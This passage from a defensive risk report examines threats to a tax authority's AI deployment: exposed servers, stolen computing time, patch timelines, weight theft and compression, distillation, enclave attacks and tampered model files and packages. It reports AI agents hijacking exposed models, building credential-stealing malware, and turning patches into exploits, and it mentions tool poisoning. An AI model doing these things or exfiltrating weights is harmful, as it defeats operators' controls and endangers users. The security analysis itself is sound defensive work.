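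Rapid7 checked the lists of installed models on 7,675 of these servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209, or 55 percent. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a source identified only by an IP address. Checking these lists misses intruders who only used the models already there, so the true share could be higher.

Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured model servers and gateways. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, or roughly 1,100 per decoy per day. About three-quarters of the requests were reconnaissance, seeking details such as model lists and version numbers, and only 6 percent of addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, so it has a commercial interest in the findings,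 but others can easily check the five-hour figure with their own decoys.

Many of these machines probably belong to hobbyists and small teams, so the counts are a poor guide to how likely a tax authority is to expose a server. They do suggest that someone would find an accidentally exposed server within a weekend. The damage also depends on what the server can do. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* notes that 48 percent of the servers in the SentinelLABS study offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other systems.

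### What stolen computing time costs

Criminals steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency, resell access to models or run further attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. Criminals also attack gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by Wiz recorded attacks on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

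Suppose the tax authority owns 64 Nvidia A100 processors and a cryptocurrency miner takes 60 percent of their capacity, as in the Ray campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100 at $3–4 an hour.

1. The miner takes the equivalent of 64 × 0.6, or 38.4 processors.
2. At $3.50 an hour, renting these would cost about $134 an hour.
3. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, that comes to about $97,000.

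A cloud customer could receive a bill of this size, but the authority owns its processors, so it would mostly pay for extra electricity. At 400 watts per processor and 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the miner would add about $2,200 a month, which a finance department might not notice.

Stolen computing capacity does the most harm when the authority needs it. If staff normally use 35 percent of capacity, a cryptocurrency miner that takes 60 percent slows nobody down. When demand rises to 80 percent in filing week, the remaining 40 percent can handle only half the requests. The register should therefore estimate the cost of this theft mainly as the cost of an outage in filing week.

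A faulty agent can also use up a system's computing capacity without any attacker being involved. An agent that works in steps usually sends the model its whole history at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), the model reads 420,000 tokens in total over a 20-step task. If the agent gets stuck and runs for 200 steps, the model reads 40.2 million, which is 96 times as many for ten times the steps. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the cost rises from 42 cents to about $40, and a faulty update that traps 1,000 agents in the same loop costs about $40,000. Reusing earlier calculations can cut this a great deal, but the agents would still take up processors that case officers need.

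An attacker can cause the same overload with short questions that require very long answers, so usage limits should cover answer length as well as the number of requests.

### The time from disclosure to attack

A patch protects those who install it, but it also helps attackers. They can compare the software before and after the patch to work out what was wrong, then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. This used to take skilled people a long time.

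In November 2026, Google reported that an AI framework had turned security patches into exploits without human involvement, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Google found the framework on an attacker's own exposed server, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. The framework watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the code, drafted exploits and launched them.

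Attackers sometimes don't need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch existed, knowing only roughly what it was about. Developers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a repair, but this may stop working because a hint in a public discussion could be enough to find the flaw.

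Attackers were already exploiting newly published flaws faster in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* cites Rapid7's figures for how long flaws took after publication to appear on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Attacks start before a flaw is listed, so the real intervals are shorter. Rapid7 credits AI and automation, but the figures alone can't separate AI's effect from other causes, such as CISA adding flaws more promptly.

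Greig (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. One was in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

Suppose the tax authority patches every 30 days, flaws become public at random times with a patch available at once, and attacks begin five days later. The authority would patch in time only the 17 percent of flaws published in the five days before a patch day. The other 83 percent would still be open when the attacks began.

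| Patch cycle | Flaws still open when attacks begin on day 5 | Average exposure if attacks begin on day 5 | Average exposure if attacks begin at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 83% | 10.4 days | 15 days |
| Every 7 days | 29% | 7 hours | 3.5 days |

If attackers take five days to exploit a flaw, weekly patching leaves them little time to use it, but it leaves them much more if they need only hours. Many organisations patch far more slowly. Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Even the 14-day limit that Quinn and colleagues use as an example of a risk tolerance would now leave attackers about nine days, assuming they take five days to exploit a flaw.

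Patching can't protect against a flaw that attackers use before it is disclosed, so operators also need other controls to limit the damage. DefenderMate's *Your Exploitation Window Just Collapsed* cites research by the company VulnCheck, which found that attackers had used 29 percent of known exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure.

### Controls and the gaps they leave

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless somebody has approved it. TrendAI recommends separating the machines that train models on sensitive data from those that answer questions, and logging the traffic between them. At the tax authority, an intruder on a case officer's laptop could then reach the gateway but not the scheduler or the management controllers. Segmentation can't stop an attack that travels along an approved path, such as a malicious request through the gateway.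 The equipment at the boundary can also have flaws. In Google's count, 14 percent of the flaws exploited between January and August were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

Denying outbound traffic by default would probably have disrupted the Ray campaign. The infected machines fetched new instructions from GitLab every 15 minutes, and the miners had to connect to an outside service to earn anything. The attackers disguised these connections as ordinary encrypted web traffic, so a rule that allowed all web traffic would not have stopped them. TrendAI advises sending any necessary connections through a proxy, a server that inspects them. An intruder could still hide data in traffic to an approved address, or do harm without sending anything out, for example by deleting the model.

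Every internal service should require a login, including those that only other programs use. This stops curious employees and intruders who have reached the network without credentials. An attacker can still get in with a stolen password or by exploiting a flaw in the login software.

To patch quickly, an operator first needs to know what software it runs. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary security scanners miss AI software because many have no record of such new programs, and they can misread version labels such as "b7824", which don't follow the usual numbering. Most also look for classic website flaws instead of a missing login. Tencent's free scanner covers more than 75 AI components with over 1,400 rules, but these rules can find only what someone has already described.

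Patching fast can break a service that people depend on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, notes that operators have old systems, limited time for testing and a duty to keep running. A sensible compromise for the tax authority would be to patch within a day or two any flaw that attackers already exploit or that strangers can reach, and to patch the rest monthly. This is feasible because exploited flaws are rare. The 141 that Google counted are well under 1 percent of the more than 67,000 published so far that year.

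If no patch is ready, the risk owner may have to switch the service off. Some website operators in Europe and elsewhere did so in October 2026 because of flaws in the programming language PHP, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026). The tax authority should decide in advance who can order a shutdown, especially during filing week.

Usage limits cap how much computing time a user or agent can consume. They work well for runaway agents, because the software can stop a task after, say, 50 steps and ask a person to review it. They can also block legitimate work at the busiest time of year. A cap on requests to the model would have missed the Ray miners, who used the processors directly. The operator can detect such use by comparing the processors' power consumption, measured outside the cluster's own software, with the jobs it meant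 to run.

### What an air gap stops

An air gap stops outsiders from scanning the system, sending it requests or remotely controlling malicious software inside it. Cryptocurrency-mining software that gets in can't send its results out, so it earns the attacker nothing.

Staff still have to carry software updates, models, containers and documents across the gap, and any of these can hide an attack. With the Nvidia flaw, for example, the malicious code arrives inside the container. Tampered models and packages, which a later section covers, can enter in the same way. A failed disk returned to its manufacturer may also carry a copy of the weights out, which is one reason TrendAI advises encrypting all such media and keeping the keys in a dedicated hardware device. The gap does not protect against insiders or an agent stuck in a loop.

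Updates arrive late because somebody has to check, scan, test and carry in each patch. If the tax authority carries in patches every two weeks and needs three days for checks and tests, a patch takes ten days on average and 17 at worst. Attackers on the open internet move faster than that, but here they also have to get across the air gap. The authority can wait to patch a login page that no outsider can reach. It should make a special delivery to patch a flaw in software that opens incoming files or containers, because the next routine delivery could contain an attack that exploits the flaw.

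An air gap would not suit most of the authority's system because taxpayers file online, staff need answers at their desks, and agents update live cases. It would suit the fine-tuning machines better, since they need no live connection. They hold old case files and produce new weights only occasionally, so staff could inspect each transfer by hand. The servers that answer questions would stay on the authority's internal network and rely on the other controls.

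## Theft and copying of the model

A thief who copies the file of weights gets an exact duplicate of the model, but this takes a break-in or an insider. Anyone who can put questions to the model can instead train an imitation on its answers. The two threats require different controls, so each needs its own row in the register.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for protection against weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with 32 experts. The report sorts attackers by resources and skill into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that would probably stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below.

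| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
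| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, securing the model server does not protect a second copy of the weights left on a test machine.

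The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

SL3 is the natural reference point for the tax authority because it is the first level that covers insiders. SL2 does not cover them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The SL3 measures include keeping a risk register.

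Use of the security-level terms has spread since 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for the top level, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. It is hard to tell how far AI companies have adopted the measures because they don't publish the level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some researchers' laptops still held model weights, which would fail SL2. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone won't bring companies to the top level.

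### How long the weights take to leave

Weights are large, and this helps the defender. The sum for the tax authority's model is short.

1. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits.
2. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries this in 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes.
3. If the operator limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same file takes 1.6 million seconds, about 18.5 days.

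*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of limiting how much data can leave a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack and whether or not the operator recognises it. The paper cites Anthropic and RAND's report for the idea.

Compression weakens this defence. Operators compress models to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* by replacing groups of weights with the nearest entries in a small codebook, then retraining the damaged model.

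| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (as stored) | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| 4 (ordinary compression) | 50 GB | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| 1.15 | 14.4 GB | 2 minutes | 32 hours |
| 0.1 | 1.25 GB | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The evidence for the third row is decent, though it comes from a small model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to 1.15 bits, scored 54.9 percent on a multiple-choice exam after retraining, against 56.5 percent for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits, but it had only a twentieth of the retraining. The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed numbers of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but didn't check whether the model still worked.

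A patient thief may hide the weights inside ordinary answers, using only part of the permitted traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can use about a tenth of the outgoing data this way. At a tenth of 1 megabit per second, the full file takes 185 days and the compressed 1.15-bit version takes 13. They also assume the defender has a fixed chance, p, of noticing the theft on any day, so the chance of completing a theft that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. If p is 5 percent, a thief sending the full file almost never finishes, while one sending the compressed file succeeds about half the time. If p is 0.1 percent, the figure Brown and colleagues use, these chances rise to 83 and 99 percent. A limit on outbound traffic therefore gives little protection unless somebody is watching the traffic. The formula may understate the defender's chances against faster thefts, because a thief who sends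 more data each day is probably easier to notice.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some called extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. How well the limits work probably depends on what the system sends out. Estimates by Brown and colleagues imply that stealing a 1.8-trillion-parameter model from a public service through text alone, using 200,000 fake accounts, would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the time falls to four months, or four days with compression.

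The tax authority's system is one of the easier cases because it sends only text to a known number of people. If each of the 8,000 staff receives ten pages a day, totalling about 30 kilobytes, the system sends 240 megabytes of answers a day. A limit of 1 megabit per second would allow 10.8 gigabytes a day, 45 times as much as needed. With a daily cap of 500 megabytes, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need about 55 days to copy the compressed file and more than two years to copy the full one. The authority would have to route backups separately, because a single backup of the weights would use 400 days of the allowance.

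A cap on network transfers does not stop an insider from copying the model to a portable drive. At 400 megabytes a second, they could copy the full file in just over eight minutes, so the authority also needs to block unapproved drives and require two people to approve any copy.

Other defences work on the data itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) relies on a model's operations being largely predictable, which lets an operator check whether the model would have produced the answers a server sends. Brown and colleagues tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3–10 percent. They also tried repeatedly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement mathematically.

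Brown and colleagues' most practical result is a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights of each copy that records where and when the operator made it. The watermark takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and it survived further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but the tax authority could use it to identify which copy had leaked.

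### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's parameters from its answers. This is easiest with small models. Suppose the authority's fraud score multiplies 20 facts about a refund claim by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. An attacker can convert each exact probability back into the total, which gives one equation, so 21 well-chosen claims are enough to solve for the 20 weights and the constant. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 study that recovered a model of this type exactly, and a 2024 study that recovered the final layer of a language model. Nobody could solve for all 100 billion parameters of a large model this way. Showing staff "check" or "don't check" instead of a precise fraud probability reveals much less with each query.

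Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering its weights. The copier collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The imitation is usually much less capable than the original, but it can save the copier a lot of time and money.

The scale of distillation became public in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million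 exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba figures can't be added because their periods overlap.

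OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. An average of four prompts per user would not trigger any sensible limit on individual accounts, so the company had to look for similar prompts across thousands of accounts.

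These figures come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic describes its evidence, which includes internet addresses and request metadata. OpenAI attributed a core group of accounts to people working for Moonshot AI but published no evidence. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supports the general accusation and names six companies, but some of its details are doubtful. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the allegations and calls distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

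In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation. Publicly available AI services are hard to protect because strangers can keep opening new accounts. The tax authority issues its own accounts, so limits on each account work much better. With a limit of 200 questions a day, an intruder using one stolen login would need about two years to match even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

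The authority should be careful about borrowing defences from the AI companies. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. If the authority did this to the wrong person, a case officer would receive a wrong answer about somebody's tax. The authority should block suspicious accounts instead.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

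Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a protected area of the hardware, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE).

1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. The operating system and its administrators see only scrambled data.
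2. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing any part of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. **Attestation.** The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret attestation key, which the manufacturer vouches for. The signed statement tells a distant computer what software is running and that the hardware is protecting it.
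4. **Release of the key.** A separate key server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If both are right, it sends the key to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

Confidential computing would help the tax authority most in a sovereign cloud, where the provider's administrators control the machines. It can't help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights from inside the enclave, and it doesn't stop anyone from using the model's answers to copy it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for routine use.

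In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that broke the protections of all three main chipmakers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. They placed a small device between a memory chip and its slot to record the data passing through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker also needs control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The physical part of the attack takes about three minutes.

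*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces the weakness in step 1 to deterministic encryption, which always produces the same scrambled text from the same data and key. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used such patterns to recover attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can also defeat steps 3 and 4 by signing a false statement that a machine is protected. The key server will then release the weights to that machine. The researchers showed this with Nvidia's system, running work outside any enclave while still passing the attestation check.

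AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because its technology was never meant to resist physical attacks, so no software update will fix the problem for AMD's customers. That is a reasonable engineering limit, but it is a problem for a sovereign cloud, because the provider's technicians can open the servers and are among the people the operator most wants to keep out. On its own premises, the authority can lock the racks, log every visit and have a second person watch repairs. Confidential computing is still useful there against network intruders, since TEE.fail does not work remotely.

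### What is worth stealing when the base model is public

RAND excludes public models from its recommendations because securing copies of a model that anyone can download has no value. A thief would gain nothing by taking the tax authority's unmodified base model. The same is true of most nationally trained models, since their developers have usually released the weights or plan to.

The fine-tuned weights may contain traces of the case files, and someone with enough skill may be able to recover some of them. The weights may also reveal how the authority decides cases. A criminal with a private copy of the model could test thousands of false refund claims on it, without usage limits or logs, to see which ones look suspicious.

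A public base model also makes the valuable part easier to steal. Many operators fine-tune by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and leaving the base unchanged. An adapter with 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model would take up 200 megabytes. A thief could copy it out in 27 minutes, even at 1 megabit per second, and download the base legally. If the authority had retrained every parameter, the thief could subtract the public weights and send only the differences, which are mostly small and would probably compress well. The daily cap of 500 megabytes seemed to protect the whole model well, but it would not stop somebody from taking an adapter in a day.

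Expensive protection is therefore hard to justify for this system. Suppose the authority's team expects one theft of the fine-tuned weights every 50 years and is 90 percent sure that it would cost between 2 million and 30 million. By the same method as for the stolen password, the average cost is about 10.9 million and the exposure about 0.22 million a year, well within the limit of 1 million. If SL4 protection cost 2 million a year, it would pay for itself only if it stopped every theft and thefts would otherwise happen at least once every five and a half years or so. A spy who wanted to know a minister's income would also do better stealing from the retrieval store, which holds exact and current records. Copying out a thousand records of 10 kilobytes each would take 80 seconds at 1 megabit per second.

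The case for spending more depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. The authority can't recall weights once they are stolen, and better methods of recovering training data could make an old theft more damaging years later. Past incidents are also a poor guide to how often attacks happen. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If the upper end of the cost range were 300 million instead of 30 million, the exposure would rise to about 1.6 million a year, above the limit.

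Removing names and other identifying details from the case files before fine-tuning would reduce the harm in that worst case at much lower cost than SL4. The authority could add the cheaper SL3 measures: one approved location for the fine-tuned weights, access for as few people as possible, and two signatures for every copy. These controls also make it harder for an insider to alter the model. The authority could turn on confidential computing if its processors already support it, but it shouldn't buy new ones for the purpose. A defence ministry that had fine-tuned a model on classified files, or a country that kept its own model secret, would have much more to lose and could reasonably aim for SL4.

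## Tampered models and code from repositories

The tax authority's staff downloaded its base model from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, along with free software to run it. An attacker who alters any of these files before the download doesn't need to break into the authority, because its staff will bring the files in, even across an air gap, and run them.

### The route from a hub to a live server

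| Step | What an attacker could change | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains and publishes the model | The weights, or the whole upload if the attacker steals the developer's account | Choice of developer, testing |
| The hub stores the model under a name | Which files the name leads to | Fetching an exact version |
| Staff download and load the model | Code inside the model file or beside it | Data-only formats, scanning |
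| Staff install packages and connectors | An update to any of them | Fixed versions, a waiting period |
| Engineers fine-tune or compress the model | The new weights | Signing |
| The server loads the model | The stored copy | A check at every load |

The hub's own systems are another weak point. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concerns a break-in that July, which a later section covers.

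### Files that run code when they load

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. Some of these instructions make Python fetch a function by name and call it, which is how ordinary models rebuild their layers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and those commands run while the model loads, before anyone uses it.

The Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights and a table describing them. GGUF, a format built for fast loading, also stores settings and a conversation template. Neither format can make Python call a function, so opening a file in either one should not run an attacker's code.

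Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New publishers seem to be moving to safer formats, though the two samples are too different to measure how fast. Most of the big language models already come in Safetensors. The risk often comes from somebody else's fine-tuned version, which may include a small pickle file of training settings.

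Scanners look for dangerous instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

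The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read, which makes ModelScan's results look better than they are. It missed seven malicious files and, judging by the percentages, failed to read another nine. An operator who let unreadable files through would have admitted 16 of the 92, or 17 percent. The tax authority should reject any file its scanner can't read.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they seem because almost every file is harmless. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, 100 harmless files would trigger about 29 alarms, and staff who investigate all 29 may dismiss the next alarm without checking it. Hugging Face's own checks labelled 21 of the popular files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found all 21 harmless.

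DITTO did far better, but on a benchmark its developers built. It also relies on a language model to judge what the instructions are for. It missed 24 malicious files with one cheaper model and made no mistakes with another.

A restricted loader is stricter and blocks any function outside an approved list. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own loader, which tailors the list to the software that made the model, blocked 51 of the harmless models. A blocked model causes the authority little trouble if the same model is available in Safetensors. If it isn't, staff can convert the file on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or taxpayer data.

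### What the safer formats leave open

A model usually comes with a configuration file, a conversation template and sometimes Python scripts. Storing the weights in a data-only format does not protect against tampering in these other files.

In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) explains that a malicious configuration file could run code even if the user had disabled code from the hub. SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports that versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x were affected. Operators who had followed the official safety advice remained exposed until they updated the library.

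The conversation template is a small program that arranges the user's question into the form the model expects. It can add text that the user never sees. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an attacker who uploaded two models with a remote-control program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders never read. The attacker later rewrote the templates so that the models began each answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the hidden program.

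Safetensors would have blocked half of this attack, because its loader rejects a file with extra bytes, but not the template, which is distributed separately. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. The scan used Düzgün's own tool, which the article promotes, and would not have counted other kinds of attack. Still, someone who picks a model at random is unlikely to pick one of these five, so attackers need a way to attract downloads.

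### Imitations and hijacked names

The easiest way to spread tampered models or code is to copy a famous name. In May 2026, a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached Hugging Face's trending list with more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its description nearly copied the original's, and a loading script fetched password-stealing software. The download count is a poor measure of how many people were harmed, since only those who ran the script on Windows were at risk.

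Some fake models are crude enough to detect by file size alone. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) found a 10.2-kilobyte "language model" that contained no weights and gave the attacker remote control. It stayed up for three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

AI agents now produce imitations too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes research by the security company JFrog on an agent that published a fake Llama model containing credential-stealing code. In the agent's first test, the code stole the agent's own credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

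An attacker can also take over a genuine name. If a developer deletes an account or transfers a model, somebody else may be able to register the old name and upload different files under it. Software that fetches the model by name will then fetch the attacker's version. Unit 42 reports in *Model Namespace Reuse* that it warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and it considers every organisation that fetches models by name alone still at risk.

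The remedy is to record a file's hash, a short fingerprint like the one attestation uses, and accept only files that match it. The tax authority should take the first hash from the developer's own website, because a hash copied from a fake page will match the fake file.

### Applications hosted on model hubs

Hubs also host small applications that let people try a model in a browser. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 of these applications on three platforms.

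Gu and colleagues found 27 applications with confirmed or suspected backdoors in their code. One backdoor had been online for a year and had spread when another user copied the application. Careless code was far more common. About 14 percent of the applications, or 139,475, used outdated versions of a popular toolkit with known flaws that can let an attacker run code, although not all of these applications are exploitable. An automated search also flagged 1,442 places where a user's input might run as a command. The researchers checked 300 of these and confirmed 83, which suggests about 400 of the 1,442 are real flaws.

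For the tax authority, the most likely accident is that a developer copies a useful demonstration application onto an internal server and never updates it. A case officer could also paste a taxpayer's letter into a public application. Gu and colleagues found 9,372 applications that logged what users typed, and Hugging Face let any user read the logs of public applications.

### How attackers reached LiteLLM through a security scanner

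Many developers install the LiteLLM gateway from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there.

1. The attackers stole an access token for Trivy, a free security scanner. On 19 March, according to Akamai (2026), they used it to put malicious code into 76 of 77 versions of a Trivy add-on that runs automatically when developers build software.
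2. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives this as the suspected source of the stolen publishing credentials.
3. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.
4. The malicious code searched each victim's machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. With version 1.82.8, installing the package was enough to start it.

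Accounts of the damage differ. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures probably deserve the most weight because it runs the registry. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one organisation's build system may download a package hundreds of times. The Next Web (2026) reports that the theft potentially exposed 500,000 credentials and that Meta froze its AI data work.

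FutureSearch explains that people noticed the attack because a bug made the malicious code launch endless copies of itself. Without the bug, the attack could have lasted longer.

Many victims installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Of the 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, 88 percent would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI estimates that 40–50 percent of all LiteLLM installations took whatever release was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions.

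If the tax authority rebuilds its gateway once a day, at a random time, with the newest packages, a malicious release that stays up for 2 hours 32 minutes has about an 11 percent chance of getting in. If the authority rebuilds every hour, the release is certain to get in. A lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, prevents this unless somebody updates the file while the malicious release is up. The hash is needed because the files under a version number may change. Until July 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials could have added a new file to an old release on PyPI. PyPI now refuses new files once a release is 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

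PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing anything new. This would easily have avoided LiteLLM's malicious versions, but it conflicts with the need to patch exploited flaws within a day or two. The authority could apply the wait to routine updates and let a named person approve urgent security fixes after reading what changed.

### Tool connectors

Agents reach databases and other tools through connectors, many of which follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A connector is code and can have the same flaws as other software. It also gives the model a written description of each tool, which the model treats as trustworthy. Yang and colleagues call abuse of this trust "tool poisoning".

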